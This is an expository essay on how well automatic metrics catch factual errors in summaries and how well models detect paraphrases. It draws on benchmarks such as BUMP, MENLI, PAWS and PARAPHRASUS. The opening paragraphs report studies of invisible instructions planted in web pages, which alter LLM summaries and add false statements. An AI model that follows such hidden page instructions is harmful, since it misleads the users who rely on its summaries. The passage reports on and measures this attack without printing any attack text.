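A web page can contain instructions that are invisible to readers but that an LLM still processes. These instructions don't change the page for a human reader, so they shouldn't change its summary. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) compared summaries of pages with and without such text. In many summaries, the hidden instructions changed the tone, introduced false statements or appeared in the summary itself. Llama 4 Scout was considerably more vulnerable than Gemma 9B to some types of hidden text.

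The comparison used ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity between the two summaries' embeddings. Both scores can fall because the model chose different words, yet stay high if the hidden text changed one crucial fact. Checking directly for the change the instruction asked for would be more informative.

Such instructions are rare on the web as a whole. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, so passing only displayed text to the summariser would remove most of them.

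### Four kinds of metric

Suppose the reference summary is "Jordan Henderson has signed a new five-year deal at Anfield". This is part of a real summary of an article about Henderson, a Liverpool footballer. The article also mentions his teammate Raheem Sterling, who had not signed a new deal. The table gives the word-overlap scores of three candidate summaries, counting "five-year" as one word.

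| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Henderson has not signed a new five-year deal at Anfield | no | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Raheem Sterling has signed a new five-year deal at Anfield | no | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Henderson has agreed to stay at Liverpool for five more years | yes | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The first candidate contains all ten words of the reference plus "not", which reverses the claim. Precision is 10/11 and recall is 10/10, so ROUGE-1 is 20/21, or 0.95. ROUGE treats the "not" as one extra word, so in a 50-word summary it would leave ROUGE-1 at 0.99.

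BERTScore compares token embeddings instead of looking for exact matches. It pairs each token in the candidate with the most similar token in the reference and averages the cosine similarities to get precision. For recall, it pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token. This helps with synonyms, so the true candidate would score much higher than it does under exact matching. But the negated sentence keeps a close match for every word in the reference, and "not" is only one token in the average.

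An entailment-based metric uses a model that estimates how likely one text is to entail or contradict another. The source should entail the summary, but not the reverse, because a summary leaves things out. Most entailment models learned from short sentences, so SummaC, a widely used metric, compares sentences:

score = average over summary sentences of (highest entailment by any source sentence)

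This rule works badly when a summary sentence combines facts from different places, since no single source sentence supports all of it. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found them biased against outputs that were heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of the source. Their results also often conflicted with each other.

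An LLM judge takes the source and the summary and returns a score or a verdict. Some systems split this work into steps. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, has a factual correctness metric that uses an LLM to break an answer into separate claims. The metric checks each claim against the reference answer and computes precision, recall and F1 from the results.

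### Planting one known error

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) built *BUMP* by paying people to insert a single error into each of a set of CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, changing as little as possible. The resulting 889 pairs test a metric in two ways. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the false version lower than the original. ROC AUC is how often the metric scores a random original higher than a random false version, usually of a different summary (50% is chance).

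The table covers the 693 pairs for which the researchers specified the type of error. Every metric compared the summary with the article.

| Metric | Method | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | how probable a text generator finds the summary | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | generates questions and compares the answers | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | token embeddings | 81.4 | 55.0 |
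| SummaC | entailment | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | word overlap | 67.2 | 53.2 |

BARTScore usually gives a summary a lower score after an edit makes it worse, but it can't reliably separate true summaries from false ones, because its scores vary more between articles than they fall when someone inserts an error. If errors lower one summary's score from 0.90 to 0.88 and another's from 0.60 to 0.58, consistency is perfect because the score falls both times, but no single threshold separates the true summaries from the false ones. A developer who wants to block false summaries needs to measure how well the metric separates them from true ones, because a live system has no corrected version to compare with.

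Errors that reused words from the article were harder to detect than errors that introduced new words. ROUGE-2's consistency was 57.1% on the first kind and 77.7% on the second. Subtle edits were also hard to detect. In one example, thieves entered a building through a communal elevator shaft. When an annotator changed "communal" to "private", only four of twelve metrics lowered their score. Nine did so when another annotator replaced the shaft with a staircase.

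#### Paraphrase against near-copy

In BUMP, a metric only has to score a summary above a damaged copy of it. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) sets a harder test, much like the one in Sentence Smith, in which a metric has to score a paraphrase of the reference above a near-copy that contains an error. The paraphrases came from back-translation. Nine kinds of error changed the content, for example by altering a name, number or pronoun or adding a negation, and three damaged spelling or grammar. The next table gives accuracy on about 200 summaries per kind of error. Its last two columns give the Kendall correlation between each metric's ranking of summarization systems and the ranking from human ratings of factual consistency. Each article had several references, and the researchers either averaged a metric's scores across them or took the highest.

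| Metric | Method | Accuracy on planted errors (%) | Agreement, average score | Agreement, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | word overlap | 18.5 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| DiscoScore | what the two texts focus on | 33.4 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | token embeddings | 59.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| BARTScore | text probability | 78.8 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| NLI-D | entailment | 80.6 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| NLI-R | entailment | 86.4 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

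ROUGE falls far below the 50% expected from guessing because the test pairs a reworded true text with a false one that copies much of the reference's wording. BERTScore does only slightly better than guessing. In one example from news translation, it gave a score of 0.982 to a sentence that called President George W. Bush "she" and 0.980 to a correct paraphrase.

The two entailment metrics work best here, but Chen and Eger chose the formula for turning probabilities into a score partly from results on the same data. Choosing it from other data lowered the average summarization result by only 3.6%. The entailment metrics were also weaker without a reference, and NLI-R's accuracy fell to 72.0% when it compared summaries with the full article. Some of the planted errors are debatable. One kind deletes up to 20% of a summary's words, and what remains may still be true.

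#### Blind spots

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, reached a milder conclusion about planted errors. They damaged human-written texts in 18 ways, including negation and switched names, and checked whether a metric's average score kept falling as the damage increased. The metrics passed most of these tests. This is compatible with BERTScore's poor result in MENLI, because even a tiny average drop passes these tests, while MENLI requires a larger drop than paraphrasing causes.

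Cutting off the end of a summary was one exception. ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore's F1 did not fall steadily as the summary lost more of its text, although recall alone did reflect the loss. Different summaries of an article tend to agree most in their opening sentences, so removing the later ones raises precision enough to offset the drop in recall.

UniEval scores a summary by asking a trained model yes-or-no questions about it. When He and colleagues replaced the summary with a few sentences that merely praised it as coherent, consistent and relevant, UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 for the real summaries to 0.905. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126, so even a crude second metric would have detected the substitution. UniEval gave the whole article a score of 0.920 when it was submitted as its own summary.

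### Harmless changes to the summary

A metric's score should also stay the same when only the wording of a summary changes. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compared the effect of correcting a real error with the effect of harmless edits. For several metrics, rewording changed the score more than the correction did. Appending a random true sentence from the source to a false summary also raised its score on most of the metrics, often by as much as fixing the error did. Adding empty phrases could inflate scores too.

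Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven meaning-preserving edits to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. UniEval handled rewordings that added a negation badly in all three collections. The scores from MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, barely changed under most edits, but it had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts. Both metrics therefore seem to penalise "not" even when the meaning of the sentence is unchanged.

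For long documents, Mujahid and colleagues used an embedding model to find the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, and gave the metric only those passages. Errors in this retrieval step can therefore cause errors in the faithfulness scores. GPT-4o wrote the edits and an entailment model checked them, so some score changes may be due to edits that changed the meaning.

### LLM judges on the same errors

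Ramprasad and Wallace found GPT-4o-mini the most robust of the six metrics they tested. It consistently scored corrected summaries higher than uncorrected ones, and harmless edits and empty phrases had little effect on its scores. Its weakness was relying on facts learned in training. With ordinary articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the researchers altered the article to contradict well-known facts, the rate rose to 3.1%, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave the higher score to a summary that was true in the real world but not supported by the article.

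*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a similar problem in question answering. All the judges it tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, became substantially less accurate when the supplied reference answer conflicted with their knowledge. Judges could also become less accurate when scoring a summary of a novel, or of a report that overturns an accepted figure.

Judges also find some errors more easily than others. In *ReFACT* (2025), models had to locate a planted error in a scientific text. GPT-4o found the right passage 66% of the time for negations and 47% for swapped names or terms, while Llama 3.3 70B found it 69% and 13% of the time. A wrong name can still fit its sentence, so a judge has to know or look up the right one.

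In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall as the number of errors rises. They wrote four increasingly false versions of correct answers to questions. In an answer about American independence, July 4 first became August 5, then 1776 became 1781, and by the last version the colonies were breaking away from Spain. RAGAS tracked the decline better than judges that gave a single verdict. This is partly expected, because RAGAS counts claims, while a strict judge might reasonably give the lowest score after the first error. Tracking the number of errors is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a summary is safe to publish.

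Gharsallah and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, FBI, in which LLM judges missed, on average, more than half of 2,400 planted drops in quality. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short hotel descriptions, some judges reported too many errors and others too few. Simple word overlap outperformed most trained metrics in that study, although it does very badly on planted errors. The judges named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may well do better.

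### Agreement with human ratings

Developers usually validate a metric by its agreement with human ratings of ordinary summaries. SAGE's human preference score rests on the same idea. But if serious errors are rare, they hardly affect this agreement. Suppose the ordinary quality of summaries has a standard deviation of 1 point, and 2% of summaries contain a serious error that lowers their human rating by 2 points. If the errors are unrelated to ordinary quality, a metric that measures ordinary quality perfectly but misses every serious error has a correlation with the ratings of

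1 / √(1 + 2² × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.96

DiscoScore, using the highest score over the references, agreed with human ratings of consistency as well as NLI-R did, with both at 0.68. But it chose correctly in only 33.4% of the planted-error tests, compared with 86.4% for NLI-R. Across Chen and Eger's metrics, those that agreed more with human ratings still tended to do better on planted errors. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, or 0.60 without the entailment metrics.

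Human ratings may overlook errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point out that one false sentence should make a whole summary unfaithful, but that annotators usually give the entire text a single label. They had five LLMs judge each sentence, then combined the judgements using a strict rule, which takes the minimum, and a lenient rule, which takes the mean. A summary with two true sentences and one false one scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the lenient one. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five LLMs on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

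A manual check supported this reading. A reviewer examined 78 flagged sentences from summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five LLMs had found an error, and confirmed that 61 were false. Such summaries made up 40% of those labeled faithful on one benchmark but only 2% on another. A metric that gives high scores despite an occasional false sentence can therefore match the labels better than a strict one.

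*GO FIGURE* (2020) listed sensitivity to errors and agreement with human judgments as separate requirements for a faithfulness metric. Sample size is another reason to test them separately. If 2% of 500 rated summaries contain a serious error, only ten summaries can show whether a metric detects such errors. A metric that catches eight of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Testers can instead plant several hundred errors of the kind that matters most.

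## Why clean accuracy overstates reliability and what adversarial scores add

A BERT model trained on QQP labeled 90.5% of ordinary question pairs correctly but only 33.5% of PAWS pairs. Both measurements are valid, but neither alone predicts how the model would do on a real site. The clean score overstates reliability wherever users or attackers submit kinds of pairs that are rare in the benchmark, and a good adversarial score can overstate it for much the same reason.

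### From shared words to inflated scores

The argument that clean accuracy overstates reliability has four premises:

1. Researchers usually collect clean test pairs in the same way as the training pairs.
2. In both sets, lexical overlap predicts the label.
3. A model can therefore score well on the test by relying on overlap.
4. In real use, or when an attacker chooses the inputs, overlap can stop predicting the label.

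If all four premises hold, a model can score high on clean data and still fail once people use it. The argument doesn't prove that any particular model relies on word overlap. To test that, a tester needs sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, or that share few words but mean the same thing.

QQP has only about 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, and only 20% of those, about 200, differ in meaning. A model that got all 200 wrong would lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. GLUE's development set for QQP has about 40,000 pairs, so it should contain around 20 of these cases. On a set of that size, the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% is about 0.3 points, roughly six times the loss from getting all of these cases wrong.

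Zhang and colleagues trace the shortage to the choice of non-duplicates, which are mostly questions that share a topic but not most of their words. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) also attributes the link between word overlap and duplicates to the dataset's design. Its BERT model scored 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on the Quora part of PAWS, so the gap was not limited to one training run.

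The figure of 0.05 points covers only pairs with identical words, and a model that relied on overlap for every pair would lose far more. The bag-of-words model in the PAWS tests scored about seven points below BERT on QQP, so BERT had evidently learned something beyond overlap. But the clean test could not show that BERT barely used word order, because hardly any test pair depended on it.

### Are adversarial pairs too unusual to matter?

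One PAWS pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Few users of a question site will submit both, so a critic can fairly object that BERT's 33.5% score on PAWS has little to do with how well it performs on such a site.

*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) partly supports this objection. It tests models on QQP and PAWS pairs selected so that, within each dataset, duplicates and non-duplicates have about the same lexical overlap. BGE-small, an embedding model, scored a random duplicate above a random non-duplicate 82.4% of the time on the QQP pairs, but only 58.8% of the time on the PAWS pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Real questions with matched overlap are therefore much easier for this model than PAWS's scrambled sentences.

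But the pairs in a clean benchmark are also typical of only some settings. If a share s of the pairs in some setting are hard in the way PAWS pairs are, then

expected accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on ordinary pairs + s × accuracy on hard pairs

The table applies this formula to two versions of BERT, one trained only on QQP and one trained on PAWS pairs as well.

| Share of hard pairs | BERT trained on QQP | BERT trained on QQP and PAWS |
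|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

The two models score the same on ordinary pairs. When 1% of the pairs are hard, their accuracy differs by half a percentage point, which most developers could ignore, but the difference grows to ten points when 20% are hard.

The share of hard pairs depends on the setting, not the model. It may be well under 1% on a general question site, but it could be far higher at an airline's help desk, where many questions differ only in which city comes first. It can also change with the system around the model, such as when a company adds hundreds of entries written from one template. Attackers choose the share of hard pairs in their own submissions, so the bottom row applies to those.

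BERT's 33.5% accuracy also depends on the mix of labels in PAWS. BERT labeled almost every pair a paraphrase, but most pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are non-paraphrases. On the same-word pairs that occur naturally in QQP, a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would be right 80% of the time. To forecast accuracy realistically, a developer therefore has to estimate how often users submit pairs that share their words and how often those pairs differ in meaning.

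Deng tested an embedding model on a simulated help system with 2,222 entries made from PAWS sentences. Of 1,289 queries that had a correct entry, 375 (29%) also had a "twin", an entry with nearly the same words but a different meaning. The model ranked the correct entry first for 71.4% of all scored queries, but for only 46.8% of those with a twin. These figures imply about 81% for queries without one. The overall score could therefore have been anywhere between 47% and 81%, depending on the share of queries with twins.

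Deng also tested 300 queries that had no correct entry, only a twin. The system should have declined to answer these, but it answered 99% of them. When a 7-billion-parameter LLM checked the embedding model's top ten results, the correct entry came first for 90.3% of the ordinary queries, whether or not there was a twin. Even with this check, the system answered 54.7% of the queries that had only a twin.

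### Contamination and tuning to the test

Clean scores can be too high for two other reasons unrelated to word overlap. The training data may contain the test items (contamination), or researchers may make choices about a model or its settings based on the test results (tuning to the test).

Rewording test items is a common check for contamination. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two LLMs with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded school science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

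Memorization of the original wording could explain these losses, but so could rewording that made some questions unclear, a problem that also affects PTEB's paraphrased sentence pairs. Memorization should matter less on newer benchmarks, which had less time to leak into training data. Results on those benchmarks were somewhat more stable, but the correlation with release date was only 0.28.

Contamination doesn't always raise a score by much. Meta estimated that 85% of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, overlapped with Llama 3's training data, and that this raised the model's scores by 14 to 15 points. For Natural Questions, it estimated that the overlap was 52% but the gain was less than two points.

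Choosing a prompt by its test score can inflate the reported accuracy even when no test data has leaked. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 400 pairs, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the sampling errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because prompts tested on the same pairs tend to fail on the same ones.

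Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*. Their similarity measure turns each text into a graph of who did what to whom, then blends the similarity of the graphs with an ordinary embedding similarity. They tried 11 weights for the blend on each test set and reported the best one. The measure beat the strongest of seven older ones by up to 7.6 points of F1. The older measures had no such weight to adjust, so some of that lead may come from the tuning.

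The worked example from PAWS illustrates the basic problem well. All seven older measures gave nearly the same high score to a harmless reordering as to a pair in which the winner and loser were swapped. The new measure scored the reordering 1.00 and the swap 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the swap by only 0.02.

Researchers can avoid this inflation by making such choices on separate data. Deng's main results use the layer of each model that did best on the test pairs. Choosing the layer on development pairs instead changed the scores by 0.1 points on average and by 1.1 at most, so tuning on the test pairs made little difference there.

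Adversarial benchmarks are open to both problems too. PAWS has been public, with its labels, since 2019.

### PARAPHRASUS

Michail and colleagues built PARAPHRASUS because they found PAWS-X results misleading. LLMs did only slightly better than chance on PAWS-X, and far worse than small models trained on PAWS. The researchers then ran both kinds of model on STS pairs as a sanity check. The LLMs gave sensible answers, but the small models labeled many pairs with clearly different meanings as paraphrases.

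The benchmark has ten datasets divided into three challenges.

| Challenge | Datasets | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | PAWS-X, MRPC and 338 very similar STS pairs | a wrong label |
| Minimize | 27,141 pairs with no paraphrases among them | any "yes" |
| Maximize | 767 pairs that are all paraphrases | any "no" |

The 338 STS pairs in the Classify challenge had original similarity ratings between 4 and 5. A semantics expert and a student relabeled them as paraphrases or non-paraphrases. They disagreed on 56 pairs, and after discussion they still could not agree on 13, which they counted as non-paraphrases.

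Michail and colleagues took most of the Minimize pairs from three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only pairs in which it does not. The rest are pairs that people rated 3 or lower in STS and in SICK, a dataset of relatedness ratings. The Maximize challenge combines the 167 guaranteed paraphrases from annotation guidelines with 600 pairs from teachers' materials, in which the two sentences are written for different reading levels. These 600 pairs are more varied but less certain to match in meaning.

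To get one overall score, Michail and colleagues average the error rates of the datasets within each challenge, then average the three results:

averaged error = (Classify error + Minimize error + Maximize error) / 3

Under this formula, a program gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Always answering "yes" gives an averaged error of about 51%, and always answering "no" gives about 49%. But the formula gives some pairs far more weight than others. Each of the 167 guaranteed paraphrases counts as much as 250 pairs from XNLI, the largest dataset in the Minimize challenge.

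The next table compares the error percentages of XLM-R, trained on English PAWS pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Michail and colleagues compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Besides the "paraphrases" and "semantically equivalent" prompts, they tried a third that asked whether the sentences were "expressing the same content". They ran each prompt with and without the PAWS examples.

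| Model and prompt | PAWS-X | MRPC | Very similar STS pairs | Minimize | Maximize | Averaged error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R trained on PAWS | 15.2 | 33.4 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3, "paraphrases" | 44.7 | 23.6 | 56.2 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | 40.7 | 45.9 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3, "same content" | 38.1 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 25.7 |
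| Llama 3, "paraphrases", with examples | 39.0 | 33.2 | 44.7 | 2.1 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, "semantically equivalent", with examples | 34.1 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3, "same content", with examples | 33.2 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 0.8 | 48.2 | 29.6 |
| Always "yes" | 56 | 33 | 68 | 100 | 0 | 51 |
| Always "no" | 44 | 67 | 32 | 0 | 100 | 49 |

Judged by PAWS-X alone, XLM-R is the best choice, but on MRPC, the ordinary news benchmark, it did no better than a program that always answers "yes". It also accepted 46.6% of the STS non-paraphrases as paraphrases, compared with 12.9% for Llama 3 with the simplest prompt. With that prompt, Llama 3 had the lowest average error in the table, even though it did no better on PAWS-X than a program that always answers "no".

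Llama 3 with the simplest prompt isn't the best choice for every system. For a site that must never merge different questions, the "same content" prompt with examples would be better, because it accepted only 0.8% of the non-paraphrases in the Minimize challenge, though it also missed nearly half of the true paraphrases. Changing only the prompt moved Llama 3's averaged error from 20.9% to 29.6%, a wider range than the gap between Llama 3 and XLM-R. Michail and colleagues compared the prompts on the benchmark itself, so the 20.9% is probably slightly too low.

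None of the models did better than always answering "no" on the 338 very similar STS pairs. These pairs lie close to the boundary between paraphrase and near-paraphrase, where the two human annotators also disagreed on one pair in six.

#### Why PAWS training did not carry over

Michail and colleagues suspected that XLM-R had learned quirks of the way PAWS was built. To add easy cases to the training data, they replaced one sentence in a quarter of the non-paraphrase pairs with a random sentence. XLM-R's averaged error fell slightly, from 27.5% to 26.3%. When they did the same to three quarters of the non-paraphrase pairs, the error rose to 36.8%, and XLM-R labelled 85.3% of the STS non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Most of the non-paraphrase pairs in its training data now combined unrelated sentences, which probably taught it to label any two sentences on the same subject as paraphrases.

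They also tested whether the PAWS labels were the problem by training XLM-R on labels from Llama 3. The average error rose to at least 34.3%, so the original labels were evidently better. They could not identify a definite cause.

Like a clean test, an adversarial test becomes easy when it resembles a model's training data. PAWS is adversarial for a model trained on QQP, but it is an ordinary test for a model trained on PAWS, because the test and training pairs come from the same process. This partly explains why XLM-R got only 6.2% of the English PAWS-X pairs wrong, compared with 33.4% of the MRPC pairs.

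Deng found the same pattern in embedding models. After training on PAWS, BGE-base scored a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase 93.0% of the time on held-out PAWS pairs. On QQP pairs with matched overlap, the training lowered this rate from 82.9% to 69.3%. Two other embedding models trained on PAWS also improved on PAWS and got worse on QQP. All three models' correlations with human ratings on the STS Benchmark fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. Excellent adversarial results alone would not have shown that the models had become worse at ordinary similarity.

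A model can pass one adversarial test and fail a similar one, even if it was not trained on PAWS. LaBSE, which had no PAWS training, passed one half of the Sentence Smith test by Li and colleagues and failed the other.

### Two findings about Llama 3

In 2024, Meta compared the PAWS and QQP scores of Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It found no sign that the models suffered from the kind of difficulty built into PAWS, either before or after they were trained to follow instructions. The 44.7% error in PARAPHRASUS measures something different, so it does not necessarily contradict this finding.

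Meta's finding is about the difference between two scores, so a model that gets 65% on both QQP and PAWS shows no gap, although it is mediocre at both. Equal accuracies on two datasets also need not mean equal skill, because a program that always answers "no" gets 63% on QQP's training pairs, 69% on the Quora part of PAWS and 56% on the Wikipedia part.

PARAPHRASUS doesn't include QQP, but it includes MRPC, another clean English benchmark. The 44.7% is an average across seven languages, ranging from 34.8% in English to 50.2% in Korean, so the English figures make a fairer comparison.

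| Llama 3 prompt | Error on English PAWS-X | Error on MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 34.8 | 23.6 |
| "semantically equivalent" | 33.6 | 45.9 |
| "same content" | 29.7 | 37.5 |
| "paraphrases", with examples | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| "semantically equivalent", with examples | 29.9 | 45.2 |
| "same content", with examples | 28.0 | 46.7 |

With four of the six prompts, Llama 3 made fewer errors on PAWS than on MRPC. This comparison is rough because MRPC's annotators accepted pairs that differed in a detail, which penalizes strict prompts. Still, Michail and colleagues' own results show no consistent increase in errors on adversarial pairs, which agrees with Meta's finding. Llama 3 did poorly on PAWS in absolute terms, but it also did poorly on MRPC under most prompts.

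The models differed too. Michail and colleagues tested only the smallest Llama 3, in compressed form, and warn that their results don't cover other LLMs. Their figures don't show how the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions would perform.

The lack of a gap also fits the argument about word overlap. BERT learned from hundreds of thousands of QQP labels that shared words usually mean a duplicate. A prompted LLM learns mostly from other text, so it is much less likely to pick up that rule. The premise that training and test pairs come from the same source also no longer holds. Contamination or the choice of prompt can still inflate the LLM's QQP score.

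### Newer models on PAWS and similar pairs

Small open LLMs still did poorly on PAWS in 2025. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) tested them without training examples. The best accuracy was 68.9% in Spanish, 70.6% in Catalan and 67.8% in Galician. Multilingual BERT had done much better in Spanish in 2019, even when trained only on English PAWS pairs.

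Deng's September 2026 tests found large differences between families of LLMs. Deng matched paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs on word overlap, so overlap alone would score near 50%, and measured each model in two ways. The first score comes from the model's answer when asked whether the two sentences mean the same thing. For the second, Deng had the model process both sentences together, took the vector it computed for the last token partway through the network, and trained a simple linear classifier on these vectors. Both columns show how often a paraphrase scored above a non-paraphrase.

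| Model | Answer to the question | Classifier on internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.6% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Llama 3's poor answers are consistent with the PARAPHRASUS results. But its internal vectors contained much of the information needed to separate the pairs, so testing only its answers would understate what a developer could get from the model.

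The comparison between the columns is not quite fair, because the classifier was trained on PAWS pairs and the models answered without any examples. When Deng trained the classifier only on QQP pairs, it scored 72.4% on PAWS for Llama 3 and 69.6% for Mistral. Those scores are still higher than those of the models' own answers, but by about 10 points instead of 30.

Qwen's 98.7% is the strongest result here for an LLM without task-specific training, but it measures ranking, not accuracy, so the model could still answer "yes" too often. The score also comes from a sample of between 150 and 300 pairs, and Qwen's developers may have trained it on PAWS. To check for memorization, Deng replaced content words with invented ones, and the classifier still worked much better on jointly processed sentences than on separate ones. Repeating that check on the models' answers would show how much of the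 98.7% depends on familiar sentences.

Embedding models remained far behind on these pairs. Most scored between 55% and 65%, and the best of 19 reached 70.1%. Rerankers, which process both sentences together, had mixed results. Three BGE rerankers scored between 88.8% and 94.0%, while three others, two of them trained on web searches, scored between 54.5% and 63.9%. Those rerankers were trained to rate a passage's relevance to a query, and a sentence with its roles reversed is often just as relevant.

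LLMs have also had trouble judging paraphrases that come from a deliberate attack. For *SPARTA*, people labeled 310 pairs of original and adversarially reworded prompts as valid or invalid paraphrases, and two LLMs, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, judged the same pairs. The best F1 was 0.749, which required a better prompt and two extra filters. The researchers chose that combination using the same 310 pairs, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

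All of these are open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well make few of these errors, but a high PAWS score would not show that they handle other kinds of edit. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two large embedding models, with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, on sets of an original text, a paraphrase and a near-copy with a different meaning. A model passed if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the near-copy. Both models were almost perfect when the near-copy named a different person, place or thing, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.
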